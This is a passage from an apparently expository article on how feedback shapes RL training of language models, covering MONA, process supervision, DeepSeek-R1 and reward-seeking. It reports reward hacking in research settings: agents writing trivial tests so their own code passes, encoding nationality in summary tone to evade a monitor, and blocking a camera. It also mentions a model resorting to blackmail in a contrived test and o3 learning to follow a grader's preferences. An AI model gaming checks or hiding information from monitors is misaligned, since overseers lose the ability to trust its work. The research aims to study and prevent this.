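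If the overseer had mistakenly assigned a potential of 1.5 to blocking the camera, the totals would still be 0.1 and 1.1, but the one-step robot would block the camera. The overseer's opinion therefore guides exploration under full-horizon training but defines the objective under one-step training. The short horizon helps in the original example because the overseer is right and the task reward is wrong. If the overseer underrated a good route that the task reward scored correctly, one-step training would keep the robot off that route.

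Between these extremes, the overseer's influence depends on γʰ. With γ = 0.99, the final potential is discounted to 90% of its value after 10 steps, 37% after 100, and less than 1% after 500.

### A short horizon for faster learning

Researchers first used nearly this formula to speed up learning. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start from a guess at the value of each state, which they call a heuristic and which plays the role of Φ. They choose a number λ between 0 and 1, lower the discount factor from γ to λγ, and replace the task reward with

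$$r + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\Phi(s')$$

The extra term appears when the designers use potential-based shaping but lower the discount factor from γ to λγ. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) when the learner arrives in state s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) when it leaves. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is discounted to λγΦ(s′), and the remainder is (1 − λ)γΦ(s′). This term vanishes when λ is 1, so the learner faces the original task. If λ is 0, the learner maximises r + γΦ(s′), as the one-step robot does.

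A shorter horizon makes the task easier to learn because the learner doesn't have to trace rewards back through as many steps. But the learner then relies on the guess for everything beyond the horizon. Cheng and colleagues prove that the gap between the learned policy and the best one is the sum of the learner's shortfall on the shortened task and the bias from solving that task instead of the real one. The bias is zero if Φ gives the true value of every state. Adding a constant to Φ changes neither the shortfall nor the bias.

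Even a poor policy can supply a good guess. In a corridor of ten cells, Cheng and colleagues used the values of a policy that moved at random as the guess. That policy earned less from the starting cell than a short-sighted one, but its values rose in the right direction, and the learner found the best policy when λ was 0.5 or lower. The learner failed to find it when it used the short-sighted policy's values with λ = 0.5.

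To protect the learner from bad guesses, the method raises λ towards 1 during training, so the guess eventually drops out of the objective. In a simulated task where a robot arm lost a point at every step until it reached a target, the method reached the best performance much sooner than ordinary training. Potential-based shaping with the same algorithm struggled. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because shaping changes the scale of the rewards, which the algorithm is sensitive to, and does not indicate that the learner can safely look less far ahead.

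In practice, the guess sometimes remained part of the training objective, although the designers had meant it only to speed up learning. For a simulated hopping robot, the best schedule kept λ close to 0.95 throughout, and performance fell when λ was above 0.98.

### A short horizon for safety

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method from Google DeepMind, keeps the horizon short permanently. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it for agents whose task reward may be wrong in ways nobody can detect. They wanted to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high return through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps working together, such as blocking a camera and then pushing in two boxes.

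At each step, a MONA agent learns to maximise

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where *r^I* is the immediate reward and *r^A* is *approval*, an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. Training doesn't add anything from later steps. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look useful to the overseer one at a time.

Farquhar and colleagues state the safety argument as a theorem about causal diagrams, which have an arrow from each quantity to the quantities it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts towards the action's score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward. For a MONA agent, they run only through the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent therefore gains nothing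 by preparing a later hack, even if it knows how. It can still gain by influencing the approval, for example by making a rater think an action will turn out well.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" tested the MONA training method in three settings. In two, the agent was a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model that acted in two steps. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the later step also counted towards the earlier one.

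In the programming task, the agent wrote ten tests for a problem, then wrote a program. Another language model rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The program earned reward for passing the agent's own tests, with a small penalty for length. The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer, because the model was already too good at such problems for training to show improvement.

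After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to make its own tests easy. Asked to sort a list, it wrote ten identical tests using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent earned more reward, but the MONA agent did better on tests that neither had seen. Both agents tried the hacking strategy during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

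In the loan task, the agent summarised an application and then decided whether to accept it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers had generated the data so that the rewarded decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. An agent that looked only at whether income exceeded expenses would be right 70% of the time.

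The ordinary agent did better than that without alerting the monitor, because it hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an otherwise identical English teacher, it warned of "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score, which was about as high as it could be without using nationality, was unaffected. The ordinary agent also hid the nationality in a run where a mistake had turned the monitor's penalty into a bonus, so the penalty did not cause the hiding.

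The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a full version of the box example on a 4 × 4 grid. The researchers derived the approval from the calculated value of each position for an agent that pushes in one box and stops. With this approval and a one-step horizon, the agent did what the designers wanted, but with longer horizons it increasingly learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but they could often still find one at which it performed well without hacking. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do anything useful, though it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

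MONA could have worked in these tests merely by guiding the agent's exploration away from the hack. To check this, Farquhar and colleagues started some Camera Dropbox agents with a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behavior in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch. Since these agents already used the hack when training began, the improvement must have come from the change in what training rewarded.

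### What a short horizon doesn't prevent

A MONA agent can still hack within a single step. In the programming task, it could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A chatbot trained to maximise approval for one response at a time can still learn to flatter the user. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are easier to detect because an agent has fewer ways to hack within a single step. But that depends on how much the agent can do in one step, which might be a mouse click or a thousand-line program. They advise making each step too small to cause unacceptable harm, which may severely limit a very capable agent.

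Intermediate horizons are harder to analyse. With a horizon of two steps, the agent chooses its first action partly for the reward on the second step. But it chooses its second action partly for the reward on the third, so rewards beyond the horizon can influence the first action indirectly.

The agent may also stumble into a long hack because each step towards it happens to look good. More generally, a longer horizon does not always bring a higher return. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the best possible return, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They therefore could not prove that short horizons rule out any particular class of hacks, only that training no longer rewards an agent for setting them up. A trained policy may also have goals that its training never rewarded, as the agent that ran past the coin did, and it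 could use a long hack to achieve them.

The other drawback is that the agent may not learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it. In Go this would have no upside, because winning is exactly what the designers want. When the reward may be wrong, however, people can't easily tell whether a surprising strategy is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the reward.

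Approval doesn't limit the agent to the overseer's ability. If the approval correctly predicts how well an expert would do after each action, and the task reward is right, a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. It picks the best next action according to those predictions, which the expert may not do. However, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on 2025 systems, because developers could probably still notice and correct reward hacking in them.

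### Why approval has to be a forecast

Under one-step training, it would be a mistake for the overseer to look at the next state and score it, though that seems a natural reading of the formula r + γΦ(s′). When the kitchen robot hid a broken plate, it gained reward because the person's opinion improved, but full-horizon shaping later cancelled that gain. One-step training doesn't count the later loss, so the robot keeps the gain.

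It is safer to have the overseer predict how useful an action will be than to have them judge it by its results. A person told that the robot is about to put broken pieces in a cupboard can object to the plan, but wouldn't know to object if they saw only a tidy counter afterwards. If approval is a forecast, the robot also gains nothing from an effect the overseer didn't foresee, however good the result looks. Whether approval came before or after the results didn't matter in Camera Dropbox, because it was calculated from the true positions of the boxes, which a blocked camera couldn't affect.

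An accurate forecast can still be unsafe. If the overseer correctly predicted the task reward in the box example, blocking the camera would have a potential of 2 and pushing the box a potential of 1, so even a one-step robot would block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in general, with perfect predictions of the highest future task reward, MONA learns the policy that is best under the task reward, so if that reward is wrong, the policy will be too. Approval protects against a faulty reward only if the approval reflects what the overseer wants.

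They demonstrated the problem in the loan task. They gave each summary to an untrained copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the resulting reward as approval instead of judging the summary directly. The agent still learned from one step at a time, but it again hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the tone influenced the copy's decision.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, from the safest to the least safe:

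1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer then finished the task.
2. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the agent carried on.
3. The overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer actually finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer uses the result.
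6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer repeats the calculation that ordinary reinforcement learning would have made.

The last method is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. A prediction market is also risky, though less obviously, because traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward without telling the overseer why. The approval would then encourage a hack the overseer didn't know about.

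Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test learned approval. In the data released with the original MONA paper, ordinary training produced hacking in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA with exact approval produced no hacking and the intended behaviour in 99.9% of episodes. Heath replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting the intended behaviour and one predicting hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward. The best run again produced no hacking, but it produced the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of episodes.

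This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agents trained for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The classifiers also learned from examples of hacking, whereas MONA is meant for situations where the overseer can't recognise hacking.

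### Rewarding reasoning steps

Developers face a similar choice when they train language models to reason. *Outcome supervision* judges only the final answer, while *process supervision* judges each step of the reasoning. Several researchers have argued that judging steps is safer, but that depends partly on how far back training carries each step's reward to earlier steps.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on school mathematics. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of them wrong. A model trained to imitate people's written solutions did about as well, with 22.3% wrong. But among solutions with the right final answer, 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's contained a mistake in the reasoning. In one such solution, a model wrote that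 "there are 2 days in a day".

Judging steps didn't always require people to label them. When Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only to predict whether the final answer would be right, its scores agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Recognising a sound step was probably easier for the model than working out the answer. Reinforcement learning against this reward model, without any human solutions to imitate, reduced reasoning mistakes to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to other fields, because bad reasoning in mathematics rarely leads to a right answer, whereas manipulating a user can easily lead to a high satisfaction rating.

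An assistant trained on a user's overall satisfaction could learn to change what the user wants into something easier to provide. The paper argues that judging each action separately removes this incentive, because a later change in the user's wishes doesn't raise the reward for the action that caused it. This argument assumes a horizon of one step. One of the paper's methods met that condition by treating each reasoning step as a separate episode. It generated 96 possible next steps, kept the one with the highest score and trained the model to imitate it.

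In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. When the model was used to pick the best of many solutions to each problem, its choices were correct for 78.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were correct for 72.9% of problems, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The paper calls this method, process supervision, "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, and notes that it also improved performance in mathematics.

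These results show that judging steps makes it easier to pick out good solutions. They don't show what a model learns when training rewards it for each step, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. The MONA experiments did reward each step during training, but the ordinary agents still hacked the reward because their early steps also received credit for later rewards.

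The name "process supervision" can also be misleading about where the judgements come from. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes the feedback people collect from the reward model developers build with it, since developers can use data about final results to train a model that scores individual steps. This is common for agents that use tools. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers estimate this from how the task turned out. Such scores have the same problem as the loan task, in which approval depended on results.

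Later experiments showed that models can exploit step scores even when the scores come from human labels. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a reward model on the judgements that Lightman's team had collected, then used it for reinforcement learning. Training collapsed almost immediately when they added up the scores of all later steps, as is usual. Planning steps scored high, while attempts to carry out the plan often contained mistakes and scored low, so the model learned to plan without solving anything.

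Crediting each step with the lowest score still to come, instead of the sum, largely fixed this, because a model can't raise its lowest score by adding more good-looking steps. The model then needed about 30% as many training steps to match the results of rewarding correct answers. Each step's credit still depends on scores through the end of the solution, so a short horizon isn't the only way to reduce such hacking. Adding correct-answer rewards for a tenth of the training data reduced hacking further and produced the best model.

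Other models exploited the reward in different ways. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that added the solution of an easier, already solved problem to their answer, split their work into more and more steps, or put all of it in a single step. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to write critiques kept repeating the same point. Its process score rose while its outcome score fell.

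Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) provide the clearest comparison of the two roles in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*. They trained a language model to edit film trailers, a job that can take more than 60 turns. One AI model scored each turn, and other measures, including a different AI model, scored the finished work. In one version, the turn scores kept the same weight throughout the 50 training updates. In another, their weight fell to zero between updates 20 and 30, and training continued using only the scores for the finished work.

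| Training signal | Overall score | Score on the longest task |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.284 | 0.152 |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 |
| Outcome and turn scores, later removed | 0.447 | 0.293 |

With a fixed weight, the turn scores were part of the objective. They kept rising while the model completed fewer tasks, because it had learned to reason for too long and make unnecessary tool calls. It scored 0.239 on the longest task but did worse than a model trained only on outcomes on the other three. When the weight fell to zero, the scores only guided exploration, and the model kept the good habits it had picked up early, such as checking the pictures.

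A short horizon would not have prevented this hacking. Zhao and colleagues already credited each turn's score only to that turn, so the model was exploiting the judge one turn at a time. The judge's input also included what each tool call had returned, so its scores were only partly forecasts.

Removing the turn scores worked because the outcome scores were a better guide to what the designers wanted. In the box example, the outcome score is the faulty signal, so removing the overseer's approval and training on the full outcome would teach the robot to block the camera.

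## Which role feedback plays in training language models

Developers usually train a language model in stages, and people supply a different kind of feedback at each one:

1. *Imitation of human text.* The model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a vast collection of web pages, books and code. Developers call the result a base model.
2. *Fine-tuning on demonstrations.* The model learns to copy examples of good answers.
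3. *Preference training.* The model learns to write answers that score highly with a reward model fitted to comparisons.
4. *Reinforcement learning on checked answers.* A program compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs its code against tests, and rewards success.

The order of training stages varies, and some developers repeat them. Feedback always defines the objective of its own stage, but a later stage may replace that objective. The role of a demonstration therefore depends on what later stages reward.

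### The four tests, stage by stage

Suppose developers want a model to solve maths problems and refuse to write threatening letters. They train it first on demonstrations of both, then finish with checked answers to maths problems only.

The maths demonstrations are an exploration aid by all four tests. If the developers had scrambled them, the model would start the last stage with poor habits and might never start to improve, but the answer key would still reward the same answers. Withdrawing them late changes nothing, because the last stage doesn't use them. If they contain wrong answers, enough practice against the answer key should correct the errors the model learned from them. A model that could try every answer without limit wouldn't need them.

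Unlike the maths demonstrations, the refusal demonstrations specify the objective, even if both are in the same file. If the demonstrators had flipped a coin to decide which letters to refuse, the model would have learned to refuse about half of them, and the maths key would never correct this. Without the demonstrations, training has no objective for letters. There is therefore no reward for the demonstrations to contradict, and unlimited practice wouldn't help because nothing scores the attempts.

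One can therefore find a demonstration's role by looking for the last stage that trained on the same kind of request. This is only a rough guide, since training on maths can also change how a model answers other requests.

Human text can also either guide exploration or define the objective. When a model trains on maths problems with checkable answers, the text guides exploration, but training could hardly work without it. A model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular 100-token solution about once in 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. Human text still defines the objective for anything that later training stages don't change, such as the model's choice of words in an ordinary conversation.

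In preference training, human comparisons define the objective by every test that applies. If raters answered at random, the model would learn an arbitrary style. Removing the reward model would leave no objective, and unlimited practice would only make the model fit the scores more exactly. This holds whether the scores measure reward or advantage. Because the comparisons define the objective, raters' preference for answers that agree with them can become part of it. If developers add checked answers to the same stage, the relative weights determine which signal prevails when the two conflict.

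Answer keys and tests are also human input, even though nobody watches the model during training. If an answer key contains a mistake, more training makes the model reproduce it more reliably.

### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

The objective also depends on the earlier stages of training, because it penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, usually the model as it was when reinforcement learning began. Under the best policy, the probability of each answer is the reference copy's probability multiplied by e^(r/c), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here *r* is the reward and *c* is the size of the penalty (the 1/β of the earlier formula).

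With a reward of 1 for a right answer and *c* = 0.1, the penalty still lets training multiply the odds of being right by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reference model is right 1% of the time, the best policy is right more than 99% of the time, but if the reference model is right once in a million attempts, the best policy is right only about 2% of the time. The earlier demonstrations therefore affect which policy counts as best, even on problems with an answer key.

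*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning models, gives a much smaller penalty of 0.001. This multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the best policy is almost always right in both cases.

Even a small penalty for drifting from the reference model affects which answers the policy favors when several earn the same reward. Suppose the reference model writes nine correct solutions in plain English for every one that mixes English and Chinese. The answer key rewards both kinds equally, so the best policy keeps the nine-to-one ratio. Without the penalty, any ratio would be equally good. The penalty therefore has little effect on whether answers are correct, but it makes the style the reference model learned from demonstrations part of the objective.

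DeepSeek weakened this constraint by replacing the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. In theory the nine-to-one ratio would survive each replacement, but in practice training also changes such ratios by accident, and the penalty then keeps the model close to a reference copy that includes those changes.

How the penalty is applied can also change what training rewards. The PPO algorithm usually applies it at every token, so longer answers accumulate a larger penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this may discourage long answers, which is a disadvantage when a problem requires long reasoning. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, adds the penalty separately from the reward.

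### Training with and without starting demonstrations

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. Its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explored. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed a simple format.

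For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and GRPO scored each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question, like the robot that has never reached its dock. The base model was good enough to avoid this on many problems. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and the model began to check its own work and try alternative approaches without demonstrations of either.

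R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore began training the next model, R1, on thousands of demonstrations, with most of the reasoning taken from R1-Zero. The researchers kept solutions with right answers and a readable format, and people rewrote some of them in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek next trained R1 with reinforcement learning on checked answers, then on a second round of demonstrations that included ordinary writing tasks, and finally with another round of reinforcement learning that also used reward models.

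| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese maths olympiad | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, no demonstrations | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| R1 after starting demonstrations | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| R1 after checked answers | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| R1 after more demonstrations | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| R1, finished | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

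The AIME scores are what one would expect if the demonstrations only aided exploration. R1 started reinforcement learning from a different point than R1-Zero and finished at about the same level. The demonstrations weren't necessary for strong mathematics, much as AlphaGo Zero didn't need human games. But the finished R1 scored about 9 points lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and 4 points lower on science. Either training stopped before the demonstrations' influence had worn off, or something in the later stages lowered the scores.

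The demonstrations affected tone more clearly. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often wrote "I", as its demonstrations did. DeepSeek chose this style because users find it more engaging, but warned that it might also lead users to trust the model too much. The style persisted because the answer keys did not reward one pronoun over the other.

To reduce language mixing, DeepSeek used demonstrations and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, accepting a slight drop in accuracy. This reward made people's wish for readable reasoning part of the objective. The preference-based reward also defined part of the objective, but DeepSeek used it only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps because longer training with it could lead to reward hacking. Using it only briefly limits how far the model can exploit the reward model's mistakes,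 but it doesn't change the role of the preferences.

The two models differ in much more than the starting demonstrations, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. R1-Zero also learned from human examples. Its base model was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, along with web pages that contained answers from OpenAI's models.

### Wrong answers with useful habits

A cleaner experiment varied the demonstrations and kept the reinforcement learning the same. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained small language models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started at a similar low level. After the same 250 steps of training,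 Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

The researchers noticed that Qwen already had habits that Llama mostly lacked, especially checking intermediate results and abandoning an approach that wasn't working. When they fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, it did as well as Qwen after reinforcement learning. Llama improved just as much when all the examples ended in wrong answers.

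This comes close to testing what happens when feedback contradicts the task reward. The reward determined which answers were right, and the examples gave the model a way to search for them. If the examples had defined the goal, a model that copied wrong solutions should have ended up worse.

The content of the examples still mattered. Llama stayed at 30–35% when the reasoning was replaced with placeholder text of the same length. Training Qwen on examples with empty reasoning was harmful because the model stopped exploring the habits it already had. An exploration aid can therefore do damage that a limited amount of reinforcement learning doesn't repair.

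When the examples taught four reasoning habits together, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking, while setting subgoals and working backwards from the target became rarer. But each of those last two persisted when the examples combined it only with backtracking. So the mix of demonstrations influenced how the finished model reasoned, even where the reward didn't require a particular method.

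Ordinary text could serve the same purpose as demonstrations. The researchers selected mathematical web text and rewrote it to emphasise these habits. After training on it, Llama again improved as much as Qwen. The experiments can't show that human demonstrations would work equally well, because another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the Countdown examples. They also covered only one game and small models, and wrong examples could do more harm in tasks where mistakes are harder to detect.

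### New abilities or better selection

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can do more than strengthen what a model already does. If it can't, the human examples used earlier in training limit the result even when the last stage doesn't use them.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on checked answers, using *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k for a large *k* measures how many it can solve at all.

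The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

A simple example shows how both results can occur. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts but never solves B. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45% because the model solves A much more reliably, while average pass@128 falls from about 96% to 50% because it can no longer solve B.

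A base model might also get credit for lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on hard problems. The base model rarely solved the 25 school problems in one set, but it had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They concluded that the reasoning of the trained models was already present in the base models. Training a model to copy a stronger model's answers did add new patterns of reasoning. On this account, training on checked answers changes how often a model uses the abilities it has gained from demonstrations.

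Later work supports parts of this account. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar crossing for Qwen3-14B, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that trained models mainly learn when to use habits they already have. It also cites a finding that, for some models, starting the answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the benefit of training.

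Others disagree that the starting model sets a firm limit on what training can achieve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that training mostly improves selection where a model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

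Pass@k alone can't show whether training gives a model new abilities. A problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts will usually look impossible in a test with 128 attempts, so training that raised the success rate to 50% would appear to add a new ability. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the training methods of the time and suggested that larger training runs and longer interaction with an environment might give different results.

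The role of feedback depends more on which answers the model tries than on what one calls an ability. The proof that feedback doesn't affect the final policy assumes a learner that keeps trying everything. A language model mainly tries answers that its earlier training made likely, so demonstrations can have a lasting effect even if they aren't part of the final objective.

### Human solutions as hints

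Some methods from 2026 use human solutions to change what a model tries, without making them part of the objective. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur et al., 2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in a standard training set, even with 32 attempts at each. The model could learn nothing from the rest because every attempt earned the same reward of 0.

Their method puts the beginning of a human or other reference solution into the prompt and tells the model to build on it. The checker rewards correct final answers as usual. This is like starting a robot at the fifteenth of twenty junctions, close enough to reach the dock by chance. The model trains both with and without the hint, since it will have no hint after training. It is not trained to copy the solution, and by default the objective contains no drift penalty.

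On a set of hard problems, training with hints solved 10% more than ordinary training, measured by pass@16. On recent competition problems, pass@1 rose from 48% to as much as 58%, and pass@16 rose from 77% to 83%. Both rose, unlike in the crossing that Yue and colleagues observed, so training with hints can make a model more reliable without narrowing the range of problems it solves.

Encouraging the model to vary its wording more made the output increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Mixing in easier problems didn't help either, because training concentrated on those and progress on the hard ones stalled. The human solutions supplied specific information that the model didn't find through general exploration.

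*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reference solution to generate hints that summarise the steps without revealing the answer. One example problem is to find every number base *b* above 9 in which the number written "17" divides the number written "97". A model without help may get the answer wrong every time. The solution rewrites 9*b* + 7 as 9(*b* + 7) − 56, so *b* + 7 must divide 56, which leaves 21 and 49 as the bases. The checker still rewards only the final answer, and the model gets no hints after training.

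A model trained with hints in its prompts may learn to solve problems only when it has a hint. Qu and colleagues rely on what it learns carrying over to the original problem. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) uses partial solutions as hints only to generate attempts, then updates the model as if it had seen the original prompt. A statistical correction compensates for the difference. Such corrections usually weight each attempt by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it. An attempt with a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the hint and 1 in 10 with it gets a weight of 0.01. On average, the weighted attempts push the model in the same direction as unhinted ones would. This makes the hint an exploration aid almost by construction, although solutions that are extremely unlikely without it get very little weight.

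### When a habit outlasts the reward

Feedback that developers intend as a specification can also have hardly any effect. In the clearest example, a run of MONA's loan task, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally made the monitor reward summaries that mentioned nationality instead of penalising them.

Under the reversed reward, the best strategy was to state the nationality openly, which would have earned the bonus and passed on the information needed for the later loan decision. But the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still hid the nationality in the tone of the summary. Farquhar and colleagues think that the model tended not to mention nationality before this training began, and that this habit shaped what it explored.

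A formula in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows why a habit can block a reward in this way. Let *T* be the share of a model's outputs that have some trait, let *s* be 1 for an output with the trait and 0 for one without it, and let ω be the factor by which a training step changes an output's probability. Then

$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s)$$

If 10% of outputs have the trait and a training step makes each of them 1.5 times as likely, the share rises to 15%. If only one output in 100,000 has it, the same step raises the share to 1.5 in 100,000. If none has it, the share stays at 0 no matter how large the bonus is. The reversed monitor would have had almost nothing to reinforce if the loan model had almost never named a nationality.

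The formula fits Farquhar and colleagues' explanation but doesn't confirm it. They found the effect by accident and didn't vary the habit to see whether the result changed. The task also called for a summary without nationality, so the model may have just followed its instructions. A more direct test would start with a model that names the nationality in, say, a tenth of its summaries, and then reverse the monitor.

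Starting habits can also matter when two ways of succeeding earn the same reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training amplifies what is already common. Suppose a model uses method A on 30% of attempts and method B on 10%, both always succeed, and everything else fails. A simple policy-gradient update raises each option's score by its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. After one update with a step size of 1, the model uses A on 38% of attempts and B on 11%. The ratio between them has grown from 3 to about 3.4, and it keeps growing with further updates.

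Demonstrations can pass on such habits without anyone choosing them. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini trained on demonstrations but not with reinforcement learning. It was sometimes confused about the date, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The researchers traced these traits largely to the "teacher" model that wrote the demonstrations. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, while deleting the prompts did not. Developers who choose demonstrations to teach one task may therefore also be specifying other behaviour, and removing the examples that look bad often fails to undo it.

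### Siding with the grader

Checked answers are clearly meant to specify success on the training tasks, but a model might also learn from them, more generally, to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 described earlier tested this by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader. In a companion paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain the measure and how they checked it.

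Suppose one copy of a model believes that the grader prefers one programming style and users prefer another, while a second copy believes the reverse. The *grader gap* is how often the first copy uses the first style minus how often the second copy does. The gap is 0 if neither belief affects the copies' choice of style, and negative if they ignore the grader but follow the users. By the same calculation, the gap for broken promises is 78 percentage points in the late version of o3, up from 16 in the early version.

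Comparing opposing authorities matters because a single belief would be hard to interpret. A model exposed to many documents about a grader's favourite style might adopt it because the style is now familiar, or because the model infers that users like it too. The researchers also set other authorities against each other, with no grader involved. The gaps between them stayed small throughout training, so the model had not simply become more likely to follow any authority.

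To check the method, they applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit its rewards. That model's grader gap on one programming style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

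In the o3 experiments, later training made the model more sensitive to the grader's preferences on matters that the original answer checks need not have covered, such as programming style. The model seems to have learned a broader role for the checks than the developers had assigned them. But the grader's preferences in these tests came from invented documents, and the results can't show which answer checks produced the sensitivity. They also can't show how strong it would be after safety training, because the tested versions of o3 had not had any.

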